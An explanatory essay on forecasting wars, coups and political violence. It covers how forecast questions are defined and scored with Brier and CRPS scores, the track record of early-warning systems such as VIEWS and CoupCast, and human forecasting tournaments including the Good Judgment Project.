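# Should AI systems give probability forecasts for wars, coups and political violence?

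## What is a probability forecast of political violence, and how is it judged?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen by a given date, as a number between 0% and 100%. Political violence covers war, armed conflict inside a state, coups, terrorism, assassination and deadly unrest. An example of a forecast is "There is a 7% chance of a coup attempt in Niger next year." A statement like "The situation in Niger is volatile" doesn't qualify, because no outcome could count against it. Scholars and governments have made such forecasts for decades. AI assistants, the general-purpose language models that answer users' requests, can now produce them for anyone who asks, and people disagree about whether they should.

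Probability forecasts of political violence come from several sources. A statistical model learns from records of past violence and assigns a risk to each country or each square of a map. Human forecasters estimate a probability from the news and from precedents, often on a site such as Metaculus that pools many people's answers. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, reads a contract priced at 30 cents as a 30% chance. A language model is given the question, may search the web, and produces a probability with reasons.

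The people who want these forecasts are just as varied. A resident may be deciding whether to leave, or a traveller whether to cancel a trip. Aid workers need to know where to put supplies, journalists need to know whether a threat is credible, and bettors want to know whether the market price is wrong. Officials have very little time once a crisis starts, which is why the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) urges American policymakers to prepare beforehand.

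Arguments about forecasting political violence often confuse three acts: estimating a probability, publishing it and betting on it. An estimate can be kept private. Publishing it shows it to people who may act on it, including those who fear the violence and those who are planning it. Betting on it gives someone a financial interest in the outcome. An aid agency can estimate without publishing, Metaculus publishes without taking bets, and a gambler can bet on a private hunch. Prediction markets combine all three acts, because traders bet on their estimates and the resulting price is public. An AI assistant that gives one user a forecast has estimated a probability and told one person. Giving a million users the same forecast is close to publishing it, but the assistant still has no money on the outcome.

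### Turning a worry into a question

A forecast can be scored only if its question defines the event, sets a deadline, and has resolution criteria, meaning the written rule and the source that decide whether the event happened. "Will there be a war?" has none of these. A question that can be scored is "Will the Uppsala Conflict Data Program record at least 1,000 battle-related deaths between this government and that rebel group in calendar year 2027?"

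That programme, UCDP for short, supplies the thresholds that many researchers use. It records a state-based armed conflict when a government and another party fight over government or territory and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. At 1,000 deaths, the conflict counts as a war. The count depends heavily on the threshold. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) gives 65 state-based conflicts for 2025, of which 13 were wars. Only eight of the 65 were between states, the kind of conflict many people picture when they hear the word "war".

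Any threshold gives odd results for cases near it. Under UCDP's codebook, a government's clashes with two rebel groups do not count as a conflict if each set of clashes kills 20 people, but clashes with a single group count if they kill 25. Twenty deaths in December and twenty more in January also fall short, because the count restarts each year. UCDP and the Correlates of War project both set the threshold for war at 1,000 deaths, but Correlates of War counts troops who die in combat, while UCDP also includes civilians killed in crossfire and bombardment. A campaign that killed 700 soldiers and 400 bystanders would be a war only under UCDP's definition. The review article *What Is Civil War?* found no consensus on how to measure civil war, and argued that this makes it hard to predict accurately when one will begin.

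Forecasters also distinguish onset, when violence starts where there was little or none, from escalation, when existing violence gets worse. On UCDP's scale, a country that passes 25 deaths after quiet years has had an onset, and a conflict that climbs from 200 deaths to 1,000 has escalated. The distinction matters when judging skill because it is easy to predict that a country at war this month will probably be at war next month.

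Coups are also hard to define and count. The standard definition, from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive. A coup succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition excludes plots, rumours, popular uprisings, foreign invasions and "self-coups", in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. When Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists, they rejected about 64%, some because the event was something else and some because they could not confirm that it had happened. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing them, reports more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 1,161 events since 1945. It includes 281 conspiracies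 that never became attempts and restores 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's junta in the capital for several hours before the government regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). A forecaster who had put 60% on "a coup attempt in Niger" would score better than one who had put 60% on "a successful coup". Powell and Thyne provisionally added the attempt to their data the same day and gave themselves a week to code the outcome, so a forecast question that relied on their coding would have stayed open until then.

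A forecasting question's resolution criteria can differ from the definition they cite. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2024) cites Powell and Thyne for its definition but counts self-coups, which Powell and Thyne exclude. It also treats the 2021 military takeover in Chad as a coup, although the US government declined to call it one, which would have forced it to halt security assistance.

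These disputes grow more heated when money is at stake. In January 2026 US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Quartz reported that the prediction market Polymarket ruled this was not an invasion, because its contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Traders had wagered more than $10.5 million on that question, and some were furious. Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026) describes how the price of a separate contract, on whether Maduro would be in US custody by 31 January, shot up around the time his capture was announced. Metaculus resolved "US attacks Venezuela before 2026?" as yes, while its forecast that the US would invade by 2029 stood at 15%. Someone who asks an assistant whether America will "go to war with" Venezuela could mean an attack, an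 invasion or the seizure of its leader.

### Base rates

Once the event is defined, a forecaster usually starts from its base rate, which is how often it has happened in comparable places and periods. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around four or five coups and attempts a year after 2010, compared with about a dozen a year in the 1970s. Across about 195 countries, the post-2010 figure works out to a little over 2% per country per year.

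Deciding which cases are comparable takes judgement. Powell and Thyne counted 13 coup attempts in Africa in 2021–2023, eight of them successful, according to Index on Censorship. Across 54 countries and three years, that is about 8% per country-year for an attempt and 5% for a success, well above the worldwide rate.

The choice of base rate matters even more for war. Most pairs of countries have no dispute, so the base rate for a random pair is almost zero, which Rao calls almost useless. Rao instead uses recorded international crises, in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time and faced a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, 17% of those crises have reached full-scale war. Crises that opened with violence led to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time, compared with about 19% for those that opened with non-violent military moves, such as mobilisation. Troops massing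 on a border are therefore a weaker sign of serious fighting than headlines suggest, but a far stronger one than the base rate for a random pair implies.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration means that events happen about as often as forecast, so about one in ten of the events a forecaster puts at 10% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, someone who gives every country a 2% chance every year may be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish a high-risk country like Mali from a low-risk one like Norway.

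*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the standard score for such forecasts, shows the opposite fault. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. Rain fell 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones, but the high probabilities were far too high. This fault is less serious, because a reader who knows the record can treat a forecast of 90% as 50%, whereas no such correction helps when a forecaster can't tell the cases apart.

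*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), an account of a contest in forecasting conflict deaths, notes that calibration matters more to someone interested in performance over many forecasts than to someone who wants a single forecast.

Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event got a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) argues that AUC is generally inappropriate for rare events because it gives correct predictions of peace and conflict equal weight. Suppose 50 of 10,000 cases turn violent, and a model flags 40 of them along with 4% of the peaceful ones. That looks excellent on an ROC curve, but the 4% amounts to 398 false alarms, so only about one alarm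 in eleven is correct.

Precision, the share of alarms that prove correct, has to be compared with what random guessing would score. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tests a conflict model on data where the event occurs in about 0.5% of cases, so random guessing would earn an average precision of about 0.005. A score of 0.2 sounds low but would be forty times better than chance.

### The Brier score and the trouble with rare events

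The Brier score folds calibration and discrimination into one figure. For each forecast, take the gap between the probability p and the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all n forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The score is "proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they believe. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes of a yes-or-no question, which doubles the score and makes it run from 0 to 2. Some forecasting tournaments still use that range, including the one in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), so published scores are not always on the same scale.

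Now take 100 country-years in which two coups occur. A forecaster who always says 2% has a squared error of 0.9604 on each coup and 0.0004 on each of the 98 quiet years. The total is 1.96, and the average 0.0196. A forecaster who always says 0% has an error of 1 on each coup and none elsewhere, for an average of 0.0200. Other strategies come out like this:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.0200 |
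| 2% every time | 0.0196 |
| 4% every time | 0.0200 |
| 5% every time | 0.0205 |
| 20% for ten risky country-years that include both coups, 0.1% for the rest | 0.0160 |

The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for declaring coups impossible when the true risk is small. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that missing the true probability by an amount e adds only e² to the expected score, where lower is better. If the true probability of a coup is 2%, a forecast of 0% adds 0.0004, the same as a forecast of 4%. It beats a forecast of 5%, which adds 0.0009, even though 5% is a reasonable estimate of a small risk and 0% is a serious mistake that could get people killed.

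Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks the Brier score is disqualified because it ranks a forecast of 0% above a forecast of 25% when an event has a 10% chance. He would instead score forecasters by the likelihood, which is the probability their forecasts gave to what happened. Anyone who says 0% before a coup then gets the worst possible score. That fits the intuition that calling a real danger impossible is a special kind of error, but it is severe, because one false zero outweighs any number of good forecasts. It seems wiser to report both scores than to abandon either.

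The useful comparison is between a forecaster and someone who just states the base rate on the same cases. The forecaster in the last row of the table shows real skill, improving on the constant 2% forecast by about 18%, even though their scores of 0.0160 and 0.0196 look nearly identical. A low score by itself means little. Hoessly notes that even a forecaster who knew every true probability would expect a score of 0.25 on coin-flip events. On events with a 2% chance, the same forecaster would expect 0.0196. A site can therefore get an impressive average by asking mostly about things that almost never happen.

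### What one outcome can show

RAND's question on African coups resolved as yes in October 2025, after an elite military unit took power in Madagascar. The crowd's final forecast was 28%. The coup does not show that the crowd was wrong, because events forecast at 28% should happen more than a quarter of the time. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, only whether it happened, so one outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. It still provides some evidence about other forecasts. If one forecaster gave a war a 10% chance and another gave it 40%, its outbreak favours the second by four to one.

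A forecast is no easier to judge when no violence follows. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), which models conflict trends on a map grid, treats the 2015 retreat of the jihadist group Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria as a short-term dip in conflict in a place where the long-term danger never waned. Some of the model's false alarms may have been real risks that happened not to lead to violence.

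Judging a forecaster of rare events takes many cases. If the true risk of a coup is 2% a year and cases are independent, there is a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 country-years, and a forecaster who always said 0% would then get a perfect score. If the true risk is 4%, there is still a nearly one-in-four chance of seeing two or fewer. Real cases are not independent, since one coup tends to make others more likely, so 100 country-years provide less information than 100 independent cases would. A person who answers a few dozen questions a year may need decades to find out whether their 2% forecasts are accurate, while a statistical system that covers every country every month makes more than 2,000 forecasts a year.

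## How well do statistical early-warning systems predict wars and coups?

Statistical early-warning systems regularly publish risk estimates for governments and aid agencies to act on. They are good at predicting where violence will continue but much worse at predicting where it will start.

Modern statistical early-warning systems date from 1994, when the CIA started funding the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics that later became the Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) describes the group's best-known model. It used only four facts about a country: its regime type, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours were in armed conflict, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Two years ahead, the model was over 80% accurate at distinguishing countries that went on to suffer civil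 war or a collapse of democracy from those that stayed stable.

Because instability is rare, most alarms from such a model are still false. If instability begins in 2% of country-years, and the model correctly classifies 80% of those and 80% of the rest, only about one alarm in thirteen is correct. In *The Future Is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby and colleagues (2020) also found that the predictive power of the Task Force's model peaked in 1995–2004, the period the Task Force had used to test it, and was weaker in later years.

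### How a system turns past events into a forecast

Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). Its data come from coders at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), who use news and other reports to record where and when each clash happened and how many people died. VIEWS adds up the deaths each month for each country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for each grid cell, a square about 55 kilometres wide near the equator. Each country or cell then gets a set of predictors, such as earlier deaths there and nearby, population, political institutions, the economy and the climate.

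Next, the modellers train an algorithm to relate what was known in one month to the deaths that UCDP recorded some months later. They then test it on later years that were not used in training. They must also leave out anything a real forecaster would not yet have known. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) forecasts each month of 2018 using data that stopped in October 2017, since live data arrive a couple of months late. The forecast for December 2018, fourteen months past that cut-off, could be trained only on examples that began by August 2016, because the outcomes of later ones fell after the cut-off.

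Their model works in two stages. One algorithm estimates the probability that anyone will die in a given cell and month, and another estimates how many will die if anyone does. The model then produces a list of 1,000 possible death tolls. If the chance of any deaths is 3%, the list has 970 zeros and 30 positive numbers drawn from the second stage. Users can calculate other probabilities from the same list. If four of the 1,000 tolls exceed 100, for example, the estimated chance of more than 100 deaths is 0.4%.

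A list like this gives much more information than a single expected death toll. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* contrasts two forecasts. One gives a 1% chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none, for an expected toll of 1.2. The other gives a 60% chance of one death and otherwise none, for an expected toll of 0.6. The expected tolls are close, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently.

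ACLED, a project that records political violence and protest worldwide, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians up to six months ahead. A country with many small attacks can therefore look worse in CAST than in a forecast of deaths. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh run conflictforecast.org, which forecasts conflict using newspaper text as well as the record of past violence. One Earth Future, an American foundation, built CoupCast, which estimated each country's monthly risk of a coup attempt from data on leaders, regimes and elections.

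Coups are particularly hard to predict. The worldwide base rate is a little over 2% a year, or about 0.2% a month. A country with ten times the average risk would still have only about a 2% chance of a coup in any one month, though about a 20% chance over a year. Plotters also hide their plans, whereas a growing insurgency carries out attacks that a model can use as data. A system like CoupCast can rank countries by their risk of a coup, but it has very little evidence for predicting when one will happen.

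It is also unclear how far ahead any of these systems can usefully forecast. VIEWS has published monthly forecasts for Africa since July 2018 and, according to *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022), expanded to the Middle East in 2021. Its country forecasts now cover the world and run three years ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a rival model against VIEWS, uses a six-month horizon, on the grounds that three months may be too short for a warning system and twelve probably exceeds the limit of reliable prediction.

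### The VIEWS competitions

VIEWS has twice invited other researchers to enter forecasting contests. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first, in which entrants forecast how the level of state-based violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Most entries did worse than a forecast of no change, and even very sophisticated models missed outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. Pooling the entries helped somewhat, and *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reports that the combined forecast did better than the average single model.

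For the second contest, in 2023/24, 13 teams submitted 24 entries. They forecast deaths in state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, by country, by grid cell or both, using data up to April 2024. They also submitted forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. The organisers asked for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each, because they wanted models that could express a small chance of a catastrophe. Teams could instead submit a single number, which the organisers turned into a range with a standard formula.

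The main scoring rule was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths, y is the actual number, and 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the CRPS adds up the squared errors on every question of the form "Will at most x people die?" Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the difference between that number and the actual one, so a forecast of 30 deaths when 50 people die scores 20.

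Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while another gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. The first scores about 1 (lower is better) if nobody dies and about 82 if 101 people die, while the second scores 30 either way. The score therefore penalizes a forecaster much more for being confident of peace when a war breaks out than for raising a false alarm in a quiet month.

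The organisers compared the entries with several simple rules. One predicted zero deaths everywhere. Another repeated the last known month. A third, which they called Conflictology, took a country's death tolls from the past twelve months and treated each as equally likely to recur. Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, list the scores of all 16 country-level entries for 2018–2023. These are the top three entries and three of the simple rules:

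| Forecast | Average CRPS | Compared with Conflictology |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder | 44.86 | 9% better |
| Observed Markov model | 45.90 | 7% better |
| ConflictForecast | 47.54 | 4% better |
| Conflictology (past 12 months) | 49.36 | – |
| Zero deaths everywhere | 56.84 | 15% worse |
| Last known month repeated | 158.16 | more than three times as high |

Only six of the 16 entries beat Conflictology, a rule simple enough to apply with a spreadsheet. The best entry beat it by 9%, a small improvement for the effort involved. Three entries did so badly that their average scores ran into the millions, which means they gave real weight to impossible death tolls.

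ShapeFinder, which came top, uses only data on past violence, with no information about politics, the economy or the news. It takes the recent curve of conflict deaths in a country, searches history for curves of a similar shape, and averages what happened next. The observed Markov model, by Randahl and Vegelius, sorts each country into one of four states according to whether it had any conflict deaths this month and last month. It then estimates the chance of moving from one state to another and simulates many possible futures. The Markov model and ConflictForecast, the entry from the conflictforecast.org team, were the only entries to beat all of the simple rules on all three of the contest's scoring measures.

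A model's average score, and so its place in the table, depended heavily on how it handled the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, even though the six years of forecasts covered more than 13,000 country-months. For the rule that always predicted zero deaths, nine of the ten largest errors came from those two countries. The rule that repeated the last known month did well in 2019 but badly in 2023, when its average score was 679. The most likely reason is Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray was at its deadliest in the autumn of 2022 and a peace agreement followed in November, just after the data ended. The rule kept predicting deaths at the wartime level for another year.

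The simple rule did even better on the live forecasts. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid cells. In the country rankings, the observed Markov model was second, and a model by the political scientist Patrick Brandt, which had scored poorly on the earlier years (132), was third. ShapeFinder was not in the top three. Those rankings covered only part of the forecast year and could easily have changed, but they are a reason to be wary of choosing a model by its results on past data.

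The margins were smaller still for grid cells. Mittermaier and colleagues' main model beat the best simple rule by about 10% in 2018, but by less than half a percent in 2021 and 2022. They report that their models later ranked first among the contestants' grid-level forecasts for the live year, but the ranking does not show whether they beat Conflictology.

### Seven of the ten deadliest countries

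By a simpler measure, PRIO (2025) credits VIEWS with correctly identifying seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Someone who picked ten countries at random each year would get one right every two years on average, so VIEWS clearly predicts where people will die far better than chance.

A fairer comparison is with copying the previous year's list. PRIO gives no score for that method, but we can work out its maximum for 2023. A list copied from 2022 would have missed Sudan, where war broke out in April 2023, and Israel and Palestine, where it broke out in October, so it could have scored at most eight out of ten. Ukraine, Ethiopia, Somalia, Burkina Faso, Mali, Nigeria, Myanmar and Syria all had wars or serious insurgencies in both years, so a score of six or seven seems likely. VIEWS's six out of ten is therefore no evidence that it beats copying, and its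 seven out of ten in 2024 is not much stronger evidence without the same comparison.

A top-ten list also doesn't measure how accurate the predicted death tolls were. VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, although the data already showed 59,600 for 2025 before the year was over. It forecast 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, down from roughly 14,000 from January to October 2025, partly because of the ceasefire in Gaza. Its forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month but was still only 4,300, compared with about 7,200 deaths so far in 2025. PRIO acknowledges that VIEWS forecasts tend to be conservative.

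Part of the shortfall is expected because the forecast is an average. If a war is equally likely to continue at 60,000 deaths a year or stop at once, the expected toll is 30,000, which will be wrong either way. Anyone using the Ukraine forecast would therefore need to see the range of possible tolls behind it. Averages that were consistently too low across many wars would still be a fault.

### Why new wars are so much harder to predict

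Past violence is a strong predictor partly because wars are hard to stop, and countries that have had one often have another, since the armed groups, weapons and grievances remain. Past violence also reflects causes that nobody has measured. If a district has had killings every month for a year, something there is producing them, and a model can forecast more killings without data on the cause.

Death counts are also often the only data that are both local and up to date. Poverty and weak institutions make a country more prone to war, but they change slowly, so they can't show whether fighting will start in March or October. Many countries publish their economic figures late, or only for the country as a whole, and some governments falsify them. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out.

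Violence is also geographically concentrated. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents another forecasting model, counts 77 countries with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025, about 40% of the total. On the finer grid covering Africa and the Middle East, only 8.9% of cells had any. Data on last year's deaths therefore greatly narrow down where a model should predict violence is likely.

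None of this helps in a country that has been at peace. After twelve months without deaths, Conflictology gives a 100% chance of peace, so the rule that led the live rankings in February 2025 can never warn of a new war. It can still score well, because 87% of country-months have no deaths in state-based conflict and it is right about most of them. Some of the contest's entries had the same limitation. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* describes one, which fitted a curve to each country's past death tolls, as unable by design to predict the outbreak of a conflict.

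More elaborate models assign some risk to quiet places, but usually very little. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, Mittermaier and colleagues' model put the chance of any deaths below 1%, but a significant number of people died. The model made the opposite mistake around existing wars. It correctly identified a dangerous area but raised the risk for a whole cluster of cells, and violence then struck only some of them.

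Better local data may not solve the problem. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi and colleagues (2022) used two decades of unusually detailed records from Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of risk factors, to predict violence a year ahead. Their models reliably identified persistent hot spots but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. Early-warning systems are unlikely to do better in countries with patchier records.

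### What the news adds

Newspapers may contain signs of trouble before anyone has died. The conflictforecast.org team runs more than six million articles through a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to appear together. The model calculates how much of a country's coverage each month falls under each of 15 topics. A second algorithm combines those shares with the country's history of violence to estimate its risk.

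The useful signal is how a country's newspaper coverage changes over time. Some countries always get more coverage of soldiers and militias than others, mostly because they have had wars before. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2018), Mueller and Rauh therefore compared each country with its own past. They found that shifts in topics helped predict when conflict would break out, particularly when risk rose in previously peaceful countries. Both a rise in coverage of tension and a drop in coverage of stabilising subjects can be informative.

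In the VIEWS contest, the team's entry came third on the main score but first on the interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that still contain the actual death toll. It beat Conflictology by 12% on the interval score. The entry used data on past violence as well as news, so the contest doesn't show how much of the gain came from the articles. It also doesn't show how the entry did on new wars specifically, where news ought to help most.

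News is an uneven source because reporters cover some countries far more closely than others, and a government preparing a crackdown may silence them first. Fifteen topics are also a very crude summary of six million articles. Language models can read the articles themselves, and researchers are now studying whether that produces better forecasts.

### The sceptics and the modellers

Some researchers, including Thomas Chadefaux, a political scientist who helped create ShapeFinder, have raised doubts about whether conflict is regular enough to predict at all. Countries with similar poverty, regimes and grievances often end up very differently, and the decision to start a war can rest with a few people whose intentions no dataset records. Political scientists have also warned for years that a well-established cause of war can still be almost useless for forecasting wars.

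The outcome data are also incomplete. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program takes most of its records from news reports, and nobody knows how many killings go unreported in places that journalists can't reach. A system trained on those records predicts recorded deaths rather than all deaths. If a massacre goes unreported, a correct forecast of it may be counted as wrong and a forecast of peace as right.

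Modellers reply that some events may look random only because information is missing, and that better data on armed groups and their motives might make them partly predictable. This is possible, but such data are not yet available, and the results from Colombia and Indonesia give reason not to expect too much from them.

The tiny margins between forecasts may reflect the way they are scored. When more than 99% of cell-months (one map square in one month) have no deaths, nearly every forecast gets nearly every case right, and a few enormous battles determine most of the score. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their own model's yearly score had a correlation of 0.99998 with the number of deaths. Its score was about eleven times worse in 2022 than in 2019 because far more people died, so the change is almost no evidence that the model had become less skilful.

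They simulated forecasts with known amounts of error to see what small differences in the score could mean, and concluded that margins like theirs probably reflect sizeable differences in quality. They also ranked the models country by country, counting only countries and years with some violence, and their models clearly outperformed the simple rules. This is reasonable evidence that the models can track violence that is under way, but weaker evidence that they can give early warning, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance which countries will have violence, and excluding the peaceful ones also excludes the false alarms.

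The other reply is that critics judge these systems by the wrong standard. When a system raises its estimate of a peaceful country's risk of war from 0.5% to 5%, peace will still usually follow, and anyone who wanted a yes or a no will call the forecast a failure. But a tenfold increase in risk may be reason enough to act for an agency deciding where to store food or whether to renew an evacuation plan. The agency can rely on the 5% only if the system is well calibrated, and new wars are so rare that checking this takes many years, even for a system that covers the whole world.

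## How well do human forecasters and markets predict political violence?

Human forecasters can use evidence that death counts don't include, such as troop movements, threats and a leader's past behaviour. The best forecasters are much more accurate than ordinary ones on world events in general, and crowds gave warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But their record on violence is more limited than their reputation suggests, and it includes large errors about how wars would unfold.

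The early evidence was discouraging. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, on subjects that included wars between states. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the experts had little reason to do their best, because they were anonymous and nobody publicly won or lost.

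### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams recruited forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions the agencies had chosen. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

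*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years and 199 questions. The project began the first year with 2,246 participants and the second with 1,648. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and most were American men. They could update a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed, after 102 days on average. The project used Brier's original score, which runs from 0 to 2, and averaged it over the days a question was open, so being right earlier improved a participant's score.

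Because the project assigned people to different conditions at random, it could tell what helped. Some people took a 45-minute course that taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others worked in teams that shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year the project put its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Researchers now often use superforecasters as the standard for judging AI forecasts. These are the average scores from the second year, where lower is better:

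| Group | First week of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 on this scale, so untrained people working alone did only slightly better than that in the first week. The superforecasters did not slip back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if their lead had been just luck. Some of their lead may have come from effort, since they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

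The biggest gain came from the way the project combined people's forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to having people work in teams or markets. They credit a further 35% to the algorithm that produced the final probability. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. The reason for the last step is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If several people with different information all arrive at 70%, someone who had all their information would probably be more confident than that. A simple formula for the adjustment is:

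p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the crowd's average and a is a number above 1, chosen to fit past results. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%, and an average of 5% becomes 0.3%. The second change could be a dangerous mistake if the question is about a coup, so an adjustment that works on ordinary questions needs separate testing on questions about rare events.

Overall, the project's best algorithms beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%, measured by the reduction in Brier score. *ACE Forecasting*, a US government account of the tournament, reports a gain of about 70% over the official benchmark after two years, on the same measure. The algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86% of their daily forecasts.

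It is unclear how far these results apply to violence. The questions included oil prices, changes of leader in Zimbabwe and clashes between China and Japan. Neither article says how many questions were about violence or gives a separate score for those questions. The tournament's organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A coup in a typical country has a base rate of about 2% a year, well below that range.

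Mellers and colleagues describe one question about killing, on which the forecasters did badly. On 1 September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have produced the same scores. Yet the forecasters made no obvious mistake, since it is right to lower an estimate as the deadline approaches.

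### Do forecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The evidence doesn't establish the popular claim that the tournament's superforecasters beat intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by 30%.

In 2010, the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where analysts traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts there, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

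The 30% figure compares that market with the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found several problems with the popular account of this comparison. The algorithm drew on the project's wider pool of forecasters, and nobody tested a group of only superforecasters. The researchers also picked the algorithm after seeing the results, although several others did almost as well. When the project's forecasters traded on their own market, they were about as accurate as the analysts were on theirs. The plain average of the project's forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market.

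The evidence suggests that good methods of combining forecasts can make up for a lack of secret information on many questions. It doesn't show that amateurs know more than specialists, because analysts chose which questions to answer and may have answered some outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

Researchers also compared the internal market with the agencies' written reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and turned each into a question for the market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were off by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 42 for those inferred from the reports.

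The study is better evidence that vague wording loses information than that markets beat analysts. On about a quarter of the questions read by more than one analyst, interpretations of the same report differed by 50 points or more. These readers also seem to have read their own opinions into the text. As technicalities and colleagues note, the readers who were better forecasters made the reports look more accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. The readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's.

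The agencies made little use of the market. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it before its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. The most common explanations were that analysts had no career incentive to use it and that decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities.

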